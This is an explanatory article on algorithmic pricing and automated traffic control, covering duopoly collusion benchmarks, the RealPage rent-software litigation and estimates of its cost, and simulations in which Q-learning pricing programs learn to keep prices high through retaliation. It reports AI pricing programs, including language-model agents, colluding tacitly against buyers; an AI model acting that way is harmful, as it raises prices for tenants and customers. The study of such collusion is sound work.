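# Algorithmic pricing and automated traffic control: AI-run coordination that people cannot easily inspect

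## What do pricing and traffic algorithms coordinate?

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends a price from data on costs, demand or rivals' prices. Hotels and airlines have used such programs for decades, and petrol stations, landlords and online shops have followed. Automated traffic control is software that times traffic lights, posts speed limits on electronic signs, changes tolls through the day and, in navigation apps, suggests routes. Algorithmic pricing has spread fast. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites figures in which the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown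 more than tenfold since 2010.

Pricing and traffic algorithms both coordinate, meaning that they make separate decisions fit together, whether or not anyone intended it. Pricing software fits the rent on one flat to the rent on the flat across the street, and traffic software fits the green light at one junction to the green light at the next. The operator is the company or public body that runs the software. The affected people are the tenants, buyers, drivers, pedestrians and residents who live with its decisions. They mostly encounter one price or one red light at a time, so they are poorly placed to notice how many decisions are connected.

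### Forms of coordination

In the simplest arrangement, one program advises many parties. Competing landlords who subscribe to the same rent-setting product, as many clients of the American company RealPage did, receive their recommendations from one source. A pricing product used by several competitors is called a common pricing algorithm. A navigation app similarly advises many drivers at once. Any of them may ignore it, but its advice to all of them together determines whether a side street fills up.

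Separate programs can also adapt to each other. One petrol station's software responds to the price across the road, the other station's software responds in turn, and over time the two prices may move together even though the stations exchange no information except their posted prices. Traffic lights can also adapt to each other. Under adaptive signal control, which changes timing based on measured traffic, each junction responds to the cars released by the one before it.

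In the remaining form, one controller directs many devices. A city's traffic centre might time every signal along an avenue, or a highway agency's software might set the speed limits on a row of overhead signs, as on Interstate 24 near Nashville. An identifiable body plans how the devices work together and can be held accountable for the result. Real systems mix the forms. For example, two rival navigation apps each advise many drivers, and they also adapt to each other, because each steers its users around congestion that the other's users helped to cause.

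Signal timing fits the green at one junction to the green at the next. A phase is the part of a signal's plan during which one set of movements has green, for example both directions of the main road. A cycle is the time the signal takes to run through all its phases once. The offset is the delay between the start of green at a reference junction and the start of green at another. Take two junctions 400 metres apart, both on a 90-second cycle with 45 seconds of green for the main road. Cars at 50 km/h cover the distance in about 29 seconds, so with an offset of 29 seconds, cars that leave the first junction at the start of its green reach the second just as it turns green. Cars going the other way that leave the second junction as its green begins reach the first one 58 seconds into its cycle, 13 seconds after the green ended, and wait another 32 seconds.

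Engineers still want such a plan because without it both streams would stop more or less at random. Every driver also benefits from signals that do not send two cars into the same space. Buyers do not benefit in this way when sellers coordinate their prices. They are protected from high prices because a seller can gain by charging less than its rivals, and buyers lose that protection once sellers stop undercutting each other.

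### A market with two sellers

Calvano and colleagues ran their simulations in a duopoly, a market with two sellers, and Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, describe this type of market as the standard benchmark for research on the subject. Each seller offers one product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make, and each chooses a price. Every buyer takes one product, the other, or nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

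$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

and seller 1's profit in each round is $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. Economists call this logit demand. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for the choice to buy nothing. The 0.25 is a parameter, μ, that measures how different the products are in buyers' eyes: the smaller it is, the more alike the products and the more sales a small price cut moves. (Nisan and Zerah write the formula with the inverse, which they call price sensitivity, so the same market has a μ of 4 in their notation.)

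The competitive price, or one-round Nash price, is the price at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone. In this market it is about 1.47, and each seller earns 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92, and each earns 0.337. Any price that sellers hold above the competitive level is called supracompetitive. As prices rise from 1.47 to 1.92, customers who still buy pay more, and the share who buy nothing increases from 6 to 27 percent.

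Each seller can gain by undercutting the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one of them cuts to 1.66, the formula gives that seller 62 percent of buyers and a profit of 0.41, while the other's profit drops to 0.20. The other seller's best reply is then about 1.55, the best reply to that is 1.51, then 1.49, and so on down to 1.47, where undercutting no longer raises profit. To stay near 1.92, each seller needs a reason to pass up the 0.41. In a market that repeats every day or every minute, the reason is that the rival will retaliate and the gain will be brief. Sellers who keep prices above the competitive level in this way, without an agreement or any communication, engage in tacit collusion.

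These benchmarks vary with the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses four sellers in an otherwise similar setting, where the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. In a simulation, the researcher knows the costs and the demand formula. An auditor, who is anyone outside the operator who tests a system, such as a regulator, a researcher or a court-appointed monitor, has to estimate both before calling a real price too high.

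### The collusion index

To compare experiments, Calvano and colleagues place the sellers' average profit, $\bar\pi$, on a scale between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

This measure, called the average profit gain or the collusion index, is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. If each seller in the duopoly earns 0.30, the index is (0.30 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.67.

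| | Price | Share of buyers, each seller | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit, each seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.47 | 47% | 6% | 0.223 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.685 | 44% | 12% | 0.300 | 0.67 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 36% | 27% | 0.337 | 1 |

The intermediate price is a little less than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it brings in two thirds of the extra profit because profit rises more slowly as the price approaches the monopoly price. The same prices therefore look more collusive when measured by profit than by price. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a mean price of 1.646 over 100 runs in the same duopoly, which it places 38 percent of the way up the price interval. If both sellers charged that price in every round, their collusion index would be about 0.57.

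A low value of the index does not prove that prices are low. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out, the index turns negative when prices fall below the competitive level, but also when they rise so high that buyers walk away (above roughly 2.35 in the duopoly). Averaging the sellers' profits can also mislead. In the round where one seller undercuts and earns 0.41 against the other's 0.20, the index is 0.72, even though the arrangement is breaking down in that round. Calvano and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring profit only after the programs' behaviour has settled.

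Researchers also disagree about what a high index is evidence of. Calvano and colleagues hold that high prices alone are not collusion, which for economists requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes price cuts unprofitable. Fish and colleagues adopt a broader definition that covers any supracompetitive outcome learning algorithms produce, even if no human designed them to do so. The narrower definition is useful in practice because it separates collusion from error. A program that ignores competitors when it estimates demand can underestimate how readily buyers will leave, and overcharge by mistake. Its owner loses money and so has good reason to replace it. The owner has no such reason if the program keeps prices high because cutting them would be unprofitable. Buyers pay the same 1.685 in both cases, so the broad definition is better for measuring harm and the narrow one for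 predicting whether the harm will last.

### Programs that learn

Many of the programs in this research use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. A pricing program tries a price, receives the round's profit as its reward, and adjusts its estimate of how good that price is in those circumstances. It usually repeats the price that has earned the most so far, but sometimes picks another at random, because otherwise it would never find a better one. For a traffic signal, the action might be to hold or change the green light, and the reward might be the waiting time saved. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, some of these methods find the best policy for a single program in a stable environment, though slowly. Calvano and colleagues stress that no such guarantee carries over when several programs learn at once. Each program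 is part of the others' environment, so that environment keeps changing as they learn.

### Rule, data and pattern

Someone who wants to know why a price is high or a light is red might inspect the program's rule, its data, or the pattern that emerges when several programs interact. The rule is the code or the learned values that turn inputs into a decision. The data can include posted prices, a competitor's confidential prices, counts from detectors in the road, and the record on which the program trained. A rule that is harmless with public data can be troubling with private data. The pattern that emerges from the interaction may not appear in any single program.

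*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2011 episode in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Two modest rules can produce this result. If one seller always charges just under its rival's price and the other always charges a quarter more than its rival's, each round of repricing raises both prices by nearly a quarter, and about sixty rounds take a $20 book past $20 million.

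The price made it obvious that bots were at fault. People can't tell that from a rent that is five percent too high, and reading the pricing rule may not help either. Fish and colleagues note that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are opaque even to their developers when firms use them to set prices, and the code and training of commercial AI are often proprietary. They conclude that one should test what such a program does. A road authority may be better placed because it has its own signal software and detector records, but it still has to simulate or observe the network to learn how the signals at one junction affect the next.

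In some cases the rule does settle the pattern. Nisan and Zerah study programs that learn to almost never choose a price that has nearly always earned less than some other available price. They prove that two such programs, competing in a duopoly with logit demand, end up charging within two small price steps of the competitive level almost all the time. The logic resembles the undercutting sequence above: the highest prices drop out, and then the next highest are no longer worth choosing. But the proof requires both sellers to run programs of this class. It also excludes programs that weigh future profit, which can forgo the immediate gain from a price cut once they have learned that lower profits follow. Nisan and Zerah regard this exclusion as the main limitation of their result, and it is a serious one because firms would pay for programs with that foresight.

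### Why AI safety researchers study these cases

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and most of it focuses on one system at a time. Pricing and traffic algorithms provide everyday examples of harm that arises from interactions between systems. Hammond and colleagues classify these harms by whether people want the systems to cooperate and whether the systems share a goal.

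Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't work together. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, only if everyone uses the same side. In one experiment, two language models chose how to make way for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before being trained on any local custom. After one was trained on the American practice of pulling right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left, they failed in 31 of 40. The models were old and worked from written scene descriptions, so we can't infer much about actual cars from these results, but they show how two competent programs can fail together.

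They use "conflict" to mean any case where programs with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one party and worse for none. For example, the agents of profit-seeking companies might one day exhaust shared resources, including roads. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. Their main example is German retail petrol, where margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

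Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to shrink as AI systems become more capable, because they will communicate better and better predict what others will do. Conflict and collusion, however, stem from incentives, and more capable programs may act on those more effectively. If so, progress in AI could help traffic signals coordinate better while weakening price competition.

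Who could step in depends on who governs the programs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organisation governs every program, settings where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Reid and colleagues wrote it for agents built on language models and do not claim that it extends further, but it fits older software well enough. A city's traffic signals belong to the first setting, and sellers who follow an online marketplace's rules belong to the second. Two petrol stations with software from different suppliers come closest to the third, because each owner can switch off only their own program.

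## How did shared rent-setting software link landlords' prices?

Landlords who used RealPage's software shared a supplier, so one company's choices about data and formulas could affect rents in thousands of competing buildings. RealPage built the pricing product YieldStar, bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in December 2017, and announced YieldStar's successor, AI Revenue Management, in 2020. Its customers are property owners and the companies that manage buildings for them. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024, and much of the public detail about the software comes from their complaint. The case settled in November 2025 without a trial, so the complaint's claims remain allegations.

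Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted RealPage's rent-setting software or similar products. In the 50 metropolitan areas they studied, the share of apartments run by adopters rose from 2 percent in 2006 to 34 percent in 2019. By then, the twenty largest management companies had all adopted such software. Adopters ran 92 percent of the buildings in Irvine, California, but 4 percent of those in Cleveland.

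### From lease records to a recommended rent

Landlords supplied records from their own buildings. According to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*, the Justice Department alleged that these records covered each unit's effective rent (the rent after discounts), lease terms, layout, amenities and whether it was leased, and that landlords also reported how many potential renters they had. A competitor can look up an advertised rent on a listing site, but usually not the rent on a signed lease.

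The software then forecast supply and demand and estimated the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the number of renters when rent rises by one percent. RealPage has said that it used aggregated, anonymised rent data from many sources to help estimate elasticity, and that a building's own supply and demand mattered much more than competitors' rents. It does not publish the formula, but a simple example shows how elasticity affects rents. Suppose a building needs ten percent more renters to fill its flats. If the elasticity is −3, a rent cut of about 3 percent will attract them. If it is −1.5, the cut has to be nearly 7 percent, which may cost the landlord more than leaving some flats empty. If the software estimates that renters are insensitive to price, it will therefore recommend higher rents, even though more flats will stay empty.

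The software recommended a rent to the manager for each type of unit and length of lease. Calder-Wang and Kim reproduce slides from a 2014 housing conference that show a YieldStar screen with two buttons, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". Another screen shows data on competitors and on the acceptance of recommendations, which would let a supervisor check how closely a building followed the software.

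RealPage says landlords may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations, but the Justice Department alleged that ignoring one took effort. According to the summary of the complaint in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2024), RealPage pushed clients to turn on auto-accept, which adopts recommendations automatically. It also says that managers using AI Revenue Management had to give a business reason for rejecting a recommendation, separately for each floor plan. Calder-Wang and Kim cite ProPublica's reporting that managers accepted 80 to 90 percent of recommendations. That rate is consistent with the alleged pressure, but also with managers finding most recommendations profitable.

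A tenant renewing a lease saw only the new rent, perhaps with a different figure for each lease length. The tenant ordinarily could not tell from the offer whether a person had reviewed the rent or whose leases had influenced it.

LRO worked differently, and the authorities disagree about how much that matters. The Justice Department described it as a less restrictive alternative that did not need the same type and quantity of competitors' private data. The Attorney General of the District of Columbia, who sued separately, alleged that LRO was "programmed to be anticompetitive". Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, compared the two complaints and found that they also conflict on whether RealPage planned to discontinue LRO. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage planned to do so by the end of 2024, while the Attorney General alleged that it had no such plans. RealPage said that LRO and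 its other products could not access each other's databases.

### How one supplier can align competitors

Suppose two neighbouring buildings compete for the same renters. When the first raises its rents by $50, ten tenants leave, and four of them move to the second. A manager who sets rents only for the first building counts ten lost tenants. Someone who sets rents for both counts only six, and so finds a higher rent worthwhile. The effect is smaller if the second building doesn't have room for all four. If both buildings use the same software, it can recommend that higher rent to each of them when its estimate of how many tenants a rent increase drives away leaves out those who move to another client's building. This can happen even if the two managers never speak and don't know that they use the same software.

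The question for RealPage is therefore whether its software used the elasticity of a single building or that of all its clients together. Calder-Wang and Kim could not establish this from public material. The difference could be large, since they estimate an elasticity of −3.26 for a typical building and −1.30 for all the buildings in their database as a group.

The effect of shared software also depends on how many competitors use it. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In Seattle, Calder-Wang and Kim put the figure at 61 for building owners, 287 for management companies and 2,796 for pricing software. Seattle's apartment market would therefore have looked very competitive if measured only by ownership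 or management.

Rent-setting software can produce joint pricing even if nobody writes it into the code. If RealPage's clients all tried higher rents in the same week, renters would find little that was cheaper nearby, few would leave, and the software would underestimate how much renters respond to price. It can make a similar mistake if it estimates that response from past rents and occupancy, because both tend to rise when a city is booming. Calder-Wang and Kim list these possibilities alongside deliberate design and learning programs that reach high prices on their own. They did not have the code and do not claim to know which, if any, applies.

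RealPage's incentives are also disputed. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the economist Joseph Harrington, who argues that an outside supplier should recommend competitive prices because inflated ones would put off potential customers. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that joint pricing becomes more profitable as more landlords join, so a supplier that recommended it could keep showing existing customers its value.

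Under joint pricing, each landlord would still have a reason to undercut the others. In the two-seller market, only the fear of retaliation prevented undercutting. With rent-setting software, the effort of rejecting a recommendation could also discourage it, and the Council of Economic Advisers argues that high prices can last when the software is hard to override. This part of the case against RealPage would be much weaker if managers could easily override the software in practice.

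### Better forecasts also move rents

Software can change rents without coordinating landlords' prices. A manager who sets rents by habit may take months to notice that demand has dropped, leaving flats empty at last year's price. Software that detects the change earlier will cut rents sooner. In a boom it will also raise them sooner, so tenants in that building will pay more than their neighbours. Calder-Wang and Kim call this faster adjustment responsive pricing. They also mention that property managers habitually keep buildings full, which can mean charging less than the landlord could get. Software that corrects this habit raises rents even if it prices each building on its own.

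Responsive pricing and joint pricing should leave different traces in rents and occupancy:

| Buildings that use the software | Responsive pricing in a slump | Responsive pricing in a boom | Joint pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, compared with other buildings | Lower | Higher | Same or higher |
| Occupancy, compared with other buildings | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Rent, as more neighbours adopt | Falls | Rises | Rises |
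| Occupancy, as more neighbours adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

In a slump, the first building to cut its rent draws renters from overpriced buildings nearby, but it loses that advantage as those buildings adopt the software and cut their rents too. In a boom, comparing buildings that use the software with those that don't cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict higher rents and more vacancies in the buildings that use it.

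### Rents and occupancy after adoption

Calder-Wang and Kim used yearly data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019, covering 37,216 buildings by 2019. They compared changes at buildings that adopted the software with changes at buildings that never adopted it but were of similar quality and in the same metropolitan area. In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, adopters charged about 4 percent less than the others. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged nearly 3 percent more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower.

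Joint pricing cannot explain the 2009 rent cut, so the cut is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive. But the difference in rents had almost disappeared by 2010, and in the paper's preferred estimate the 2009 gain in occupancy is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Landlords may also have adopted the software in response to local conditions, so another estimate predicts adoption from the management company's exposure to the software in other cities. It puts the 2009 cut at around 16 percent, which supports the direction of the effect, but the size is still quite uncertain.

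They next looked at adopters in different census tracts, which are small neighbourhood areas. When YieldStar's share of a tract's apartments rose by ten percentage points, rents at YieldStar buildings rose by about 0.4 percent and occupancy fell by about 0.4 points. For LRO the figures were 0.7 percent and nearly 0.6 points. In the table, only the joint-pricing column has rents rising while occupancy falls. Growing demand does not explain this pattern well, since it should have raised occupancy, but rising costs could. The YieldStar result was also no longer statistically significant when they measured adoption by zip code, a larger area.

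To separate costs from joint pricing, Calder-Wang and Kim modeled how renters choose apartments in ten cities. For each building, they calculated the markup over cost that a landlord would choose alone and the larger markup that landlords with the same software would choose together. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's running costs. Those costs should not depend on how many similar buildings it competes with, so the better explanation, separate or joint pricing, is the one whose cost estimates depend less on that number.

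The test favored joint pricing. For the years before RealPage bought LRO, the test statistic was 2.21 for LRO's users and 2.82 for YieldStar's, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives 2.67 and 2.93.) The result also held in a stricter version of the test, which assumed that buildings with the same management company would price together even without the software. A separate test found no significant evidence that LRO's users coordinated with YieldStar's.

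The 2017 acquisition provides another test of whether clients of the same software priced jointly. If they did, combining two groups of clients should have raised rents most where both products were common. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. They think this is because RealPage kept the two products separate, and they give decent evidence, including that LRO's user base stayed at about 1.5 million apartments. But they acknowledge that the finding is also consistent with no joint pricing. For 2018 and 2019, their main test could not distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's clients from competition, although it did favour partial coordination.

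All of these tests compare joint pricing with a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit, and the model that fits better could still be wrong. Pooled data might change rents without any coordination, by changing what each landlord knows about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) have drafted a model meant to separate this effect from collusion, in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. The earlier study also uses annual data and treats each year's pricing as a separate decision, so it would miss landlords responding to each other week by week.

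### Two estimates of the cost

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised the average monthly rent in buildings that used the software by $25, or about 1.4 percent, in 2019. If all of RealPage's clients had priced together after the acquisition, the increase would have been $53. Across the roughly 4.2 million apartments priced with the software, $25 a month comes to $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not match its monthly figure.

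The Council of Economic Advisers arrived at a much higher number: $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Its method, set out in an *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), starts from a standard rule for the most profitable price:

$$\frac{p-c}{p}=\frac{1}{|\varepsilon|}$$

where $p$ is the rent, $c$ is the cost of supplying one more apartment and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. The Council took elasticities of −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all apartments from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. It assumed that the elasticity for a group of clients moves in a straight line from the first number to the second as the group's market share grows.

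For example, in a city where one program recommends rents for a quarter of apartments and the average rent is $1,750, the group's elasticity is about −4.08. If the $1,750 reflects joint pricing, the rule implies a cost of $1,321 per apartment. A landlord with that cost and an elasticity of −4.79 would charge $1,669. The difference, $81 a month, is the estimated cost of coordination. The Council made this calculation for each metropolitan area, treating LRO as one group and YieldStar and its successor as another.

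The Council assumes in this calculation that landlords coordinate. It cites Calder-Wang and Kim's work as support for that assumption and does not test it again. If the landlords in the example were competing, $1,750 would be the competitive rent and the true cost would be zero. The Council also notes that the software should not be blamed if landlords would have coordinated without it.

Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised their elasticities to −3.26 and −1.30. Putting these numbers into the Council's formula would raise the $81 in the example to about $137, so the revision does not explain why their own estimate is lower than the Council's. A more likely reason is that the two methods treat renters who leave a building differently. The Council's formula uses market share to infer how many of them would move to another landlord who uses the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate where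 renters go, and in their model 79 percent of those who leave a building in the database choose a home outside the database. Few of the rest move to a building with the same software, so landlords gain little by pricing together. The two estimates also cover different years and cities, but Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 estimate uses better data.

When some landlords raise rents, others can raise theirs too. Neither figure includes what tenants in those other buildings pay, so both may be too low in that respect.

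Landlords who adopted the software charged higher rents in good years partly for reasons unrelated to coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software charged about 1.5 times the most profitable markup in 2009 to 2011, but only about 0.7 times that markup in 2016 to 2019. Adopters charged more in the later years partly because the software moved them towards a markup that each landlord would have found profitable on its own, and a ban on coordination would not remove that part of the increase.

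### Lawsuits and settlements

RealPage has denied wrongdoing throughout. In its reply to the government's suit, quoted in Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*, the company called the allegations "baseless" and its products "legally compliant". Bloomberg Government reported that RealPage also said the products worked basically as they had when the Justice Department reviewed them. Even if that is true, an unchanged program can have a larger effect on rents once more competitors use it.

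Tenants also filed class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and these ended up before a federal court in Tennessee (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The court applied the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's actual effects on competition, instead of treating the claims as ordinary price-fixing, which American law condemns without examining its effects. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court gave weight to landlords having signed up at different times, not having communicated directly, and not having fully delegated their pricing to the algorithm. It also cited the lack of any means of enforcement and the novelty of algorithmic pricing. Auto-accept and the rules on rejecting recommendations bear directly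 on two of those points, delegation and enforcement.

A group of landlords and management companies, including Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the United States, then settled for $359,925,000. The court gave its final approval on 15 October 2026. The settling companies deny all the allegations but agreed to change their business practices. Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right. Anyone who paid rent directly to the owner or manager of a property licensed to use LRO, YieldStar or AI Revenue Management between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 can file a claim until 29 January 2027.

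The sum is less than a tenth of what the Council estimated tenants lost in 2023 alone, and less than a third of the annual cost implied by Calder-Wang and Kim's figures. It does not measure the harm, since both sides settled to avoid the risk and expense of further litigation. The research also covers little of the class period, because Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, just over a year after that period begins and before AI Revenue Management existed.

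The October approval did not end the tenants' claims against RealPage itself. Although Strupp's headline describes the case as wrapping up, the order she quotes dismisses it only "as to the Settling Defendants", and RealPage is not on the settlement website's list of those defendants. If the claims against RealPage are over, a separate settlement or ruling must have ended them. Calder-Wang and Kim reported in February 2026 that suits by state attorneys general and suits against other suppliers, such as Yardi Systems, were also continuing.

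## Can pricing programs learn to keep prices high without communicating?

Unlike the landlords who used RealPage's software, competitors may have no supplier in common, and each one's pricing program may have data only on its own sales and its rivals' posted prices. In simulations, some such programs still learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known of these simulations. Earlier ones had also produced high prices, but Calvano and colleagues say theirs were the first to show clearly that the programs had learned to collude and had not just failed to find the best price.

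Outsiders know little about the pricing software that firms actually run. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that Watkins proposed in 1989. They chose it partly because it is popular among computer scientists and partly because a few numbers are enough to describe it completely.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a state, the information the program uses to choose a price. In the two-seller market described earlier, the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. Each column stands for a price the program could charge now. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total profit the program will earn from now on if it charges price $a$ in state $s$ and the best available price in every later round. Later profit counts for less, so with a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.95, a profit of 1 in the next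 round counts as 0.95 now. The simulation allowed 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, so the table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

After each round the program corrects a single entry, using the profit $\pi$ it has just earned and the new state $s'$:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

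The part in square brackets is a new estimate, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. The program's table values charging 1.78 again at 6.46, which is what a profit of 0.323 in every round adds up to after discounting. It values a cut to 1.66 slightly higher, at 6.48, so the program cuts. The rival stays at 1.78, and the program earns 0.352. But in the new state, with prices of 1.66 and 1.78, the best entry is only 6.20, because the rival has usually followed such cuts with a cut of its own. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry for the cut becomes

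$$0.85 \times 6.48 + 0.15 \times (0.352 + 0.95 \times 6.20) = 6.44$$

The cut raised that round's profit, yet its estimated value is now below 6.46. The next time both prices stand at 1.78, the program will leave its own price alone unless it is experimenting. (The profits here come from the demand formula, while the table entries are invented for the example.)

At first the program chooses all its prices at random, and the share of random choices shrinks as $e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far. In the main experiment $\beta$ was 0.000004, so two thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million.

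The code is little more than a list of prices, the update rule and this schedule for experimenting. It contains no instruction to collude, match the other seller or retaliate, and the program cannot send messages. If the program learns to retaliate, the only trace will be a pattern in its 3,375 estimates.

### Where prices settled

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. Nearly all sessions settled, meaning that neither program's preferred price changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive rounds. The average collusion index ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations and was 0.85 in the main experiment. If both sellers charged the same price throughout, 0.85 would correspond to a price of about 1.77, a fifth above the competitive price. At that price, about 17 percent of buyers would buy nothing, compared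 with 6 percent under competition.

The programs reached these profits in different ways. In just over a quarter of sessions they charged an identical, constant price. In others one seller stayed permanently cheaper, or prices moved in a short cycle. High profits also survived most changes to the market:

| Market | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers (main experiment) | 0.85 |
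| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Demand varies at random | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Identical products | Above 0.77 |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

Entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Punishments became mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases. This is an important limitation because competitors come and go in most markets. Each change was also tested separately, but several might occur together in a real market.

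### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know why neither program undercuts the other, since high profits alone don't show the reason. They waited until the programs had settled on their strategies, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow what they had learned.

In the sessions where both programs had settled at 1.78, the other program responded to the forced cut by lowering its price about 13 percent in the next round, to roughly 1.54, whether the cut had been large or small. The program that had made the cut also stayed below 1.78 in that round. After a forced cut to 1.66, it lowered its price by about another 5 percent, to about 1.58. Its profit at those prices, calculated from the demand formula, was about 0.25. It had gained 0.03 in the round of the cut, but it lost almost 0.08 in the next round and more as prices climbed back. In most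 sessions the episode ended after five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the program's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average, and across all sessions it was unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

After a small price cut, both programs made bigger cuts, which makes sense only if one was punishing the cut and the other anticipated the punishment. If the programs were simply drifting back to their usual prices, a small cut should have led to a small recovery. The punishment was milder than it could have been, because prices stayed above the competitive level, and it was always followed by a gradual return. The programs in these simulations never used grim trigger, a strategy common in textbook models of collusion, in which one price cut ends cooperation for good. Calvano and colleagues think this is because programs that experiment will sooner or later cut prices by accident,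 and under grim trigger a single accident would keep both in a price war.

They also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. A program with no memory of past prices can't react to a price cut, and a program that ignores future profit isn't deterred by retaliation. Without memory, prices ended up close to competitive. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, of which up to 0.12 could come from rounding, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 allowed. The same update rule produced collusion or near-competition depending on whether retaliation could work, which is strong evidence that retaliation kept the prices high.

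### Learning takes too long for most markets

Training these programs from scratch on real customers would be impractical. In the middle of the range of settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes and more than 2,300 years if they change once a day. The seller would also have to accept random prices for much of that time. With those settings, the formula for experimentation implies that 37 percent of prices are still random after 100,000 rounds, or nearly a year of five-minute rounds, though the paper's text gives 14 percent.

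Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue but give reasons not to dismiss the result. Profits began to rise well before the programs settled. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation first, as developers do with programs that play board games. To test how well such training would carry over, the researchers paired settled programs with new partners and switched off experimentation. The collusion index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old partner. The index then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level.

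The test partly answers the objection but also supports it. Even at a tenth of several years, pre-trained programs would need months to start colluding, and costs and competitors may change in that time. The test also paired programs of the same type, and two firms may well use different ones. But Q-learning is unusually slow because it corrects one estimate at a time, even when neighbouring prices should have similar values. Methods that update many estimates together could be much faster, and pricing agents built on language models can adapt within a few dozen rounds. The objection is therefore strong against Q-learning but weaker against the software that firms might adopt next.

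### Other learning programs usually compete

High prices also depend on which learning method the sellers use. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired each of seven standard learning programs with every other and with a copy of itself. They ran each of the resulting 28 two-seller markets ten times for 10 million rounds. All buyers went to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if prices were equal, so a seller could win the whole market by undercutting its rival by one step on the list of prices.

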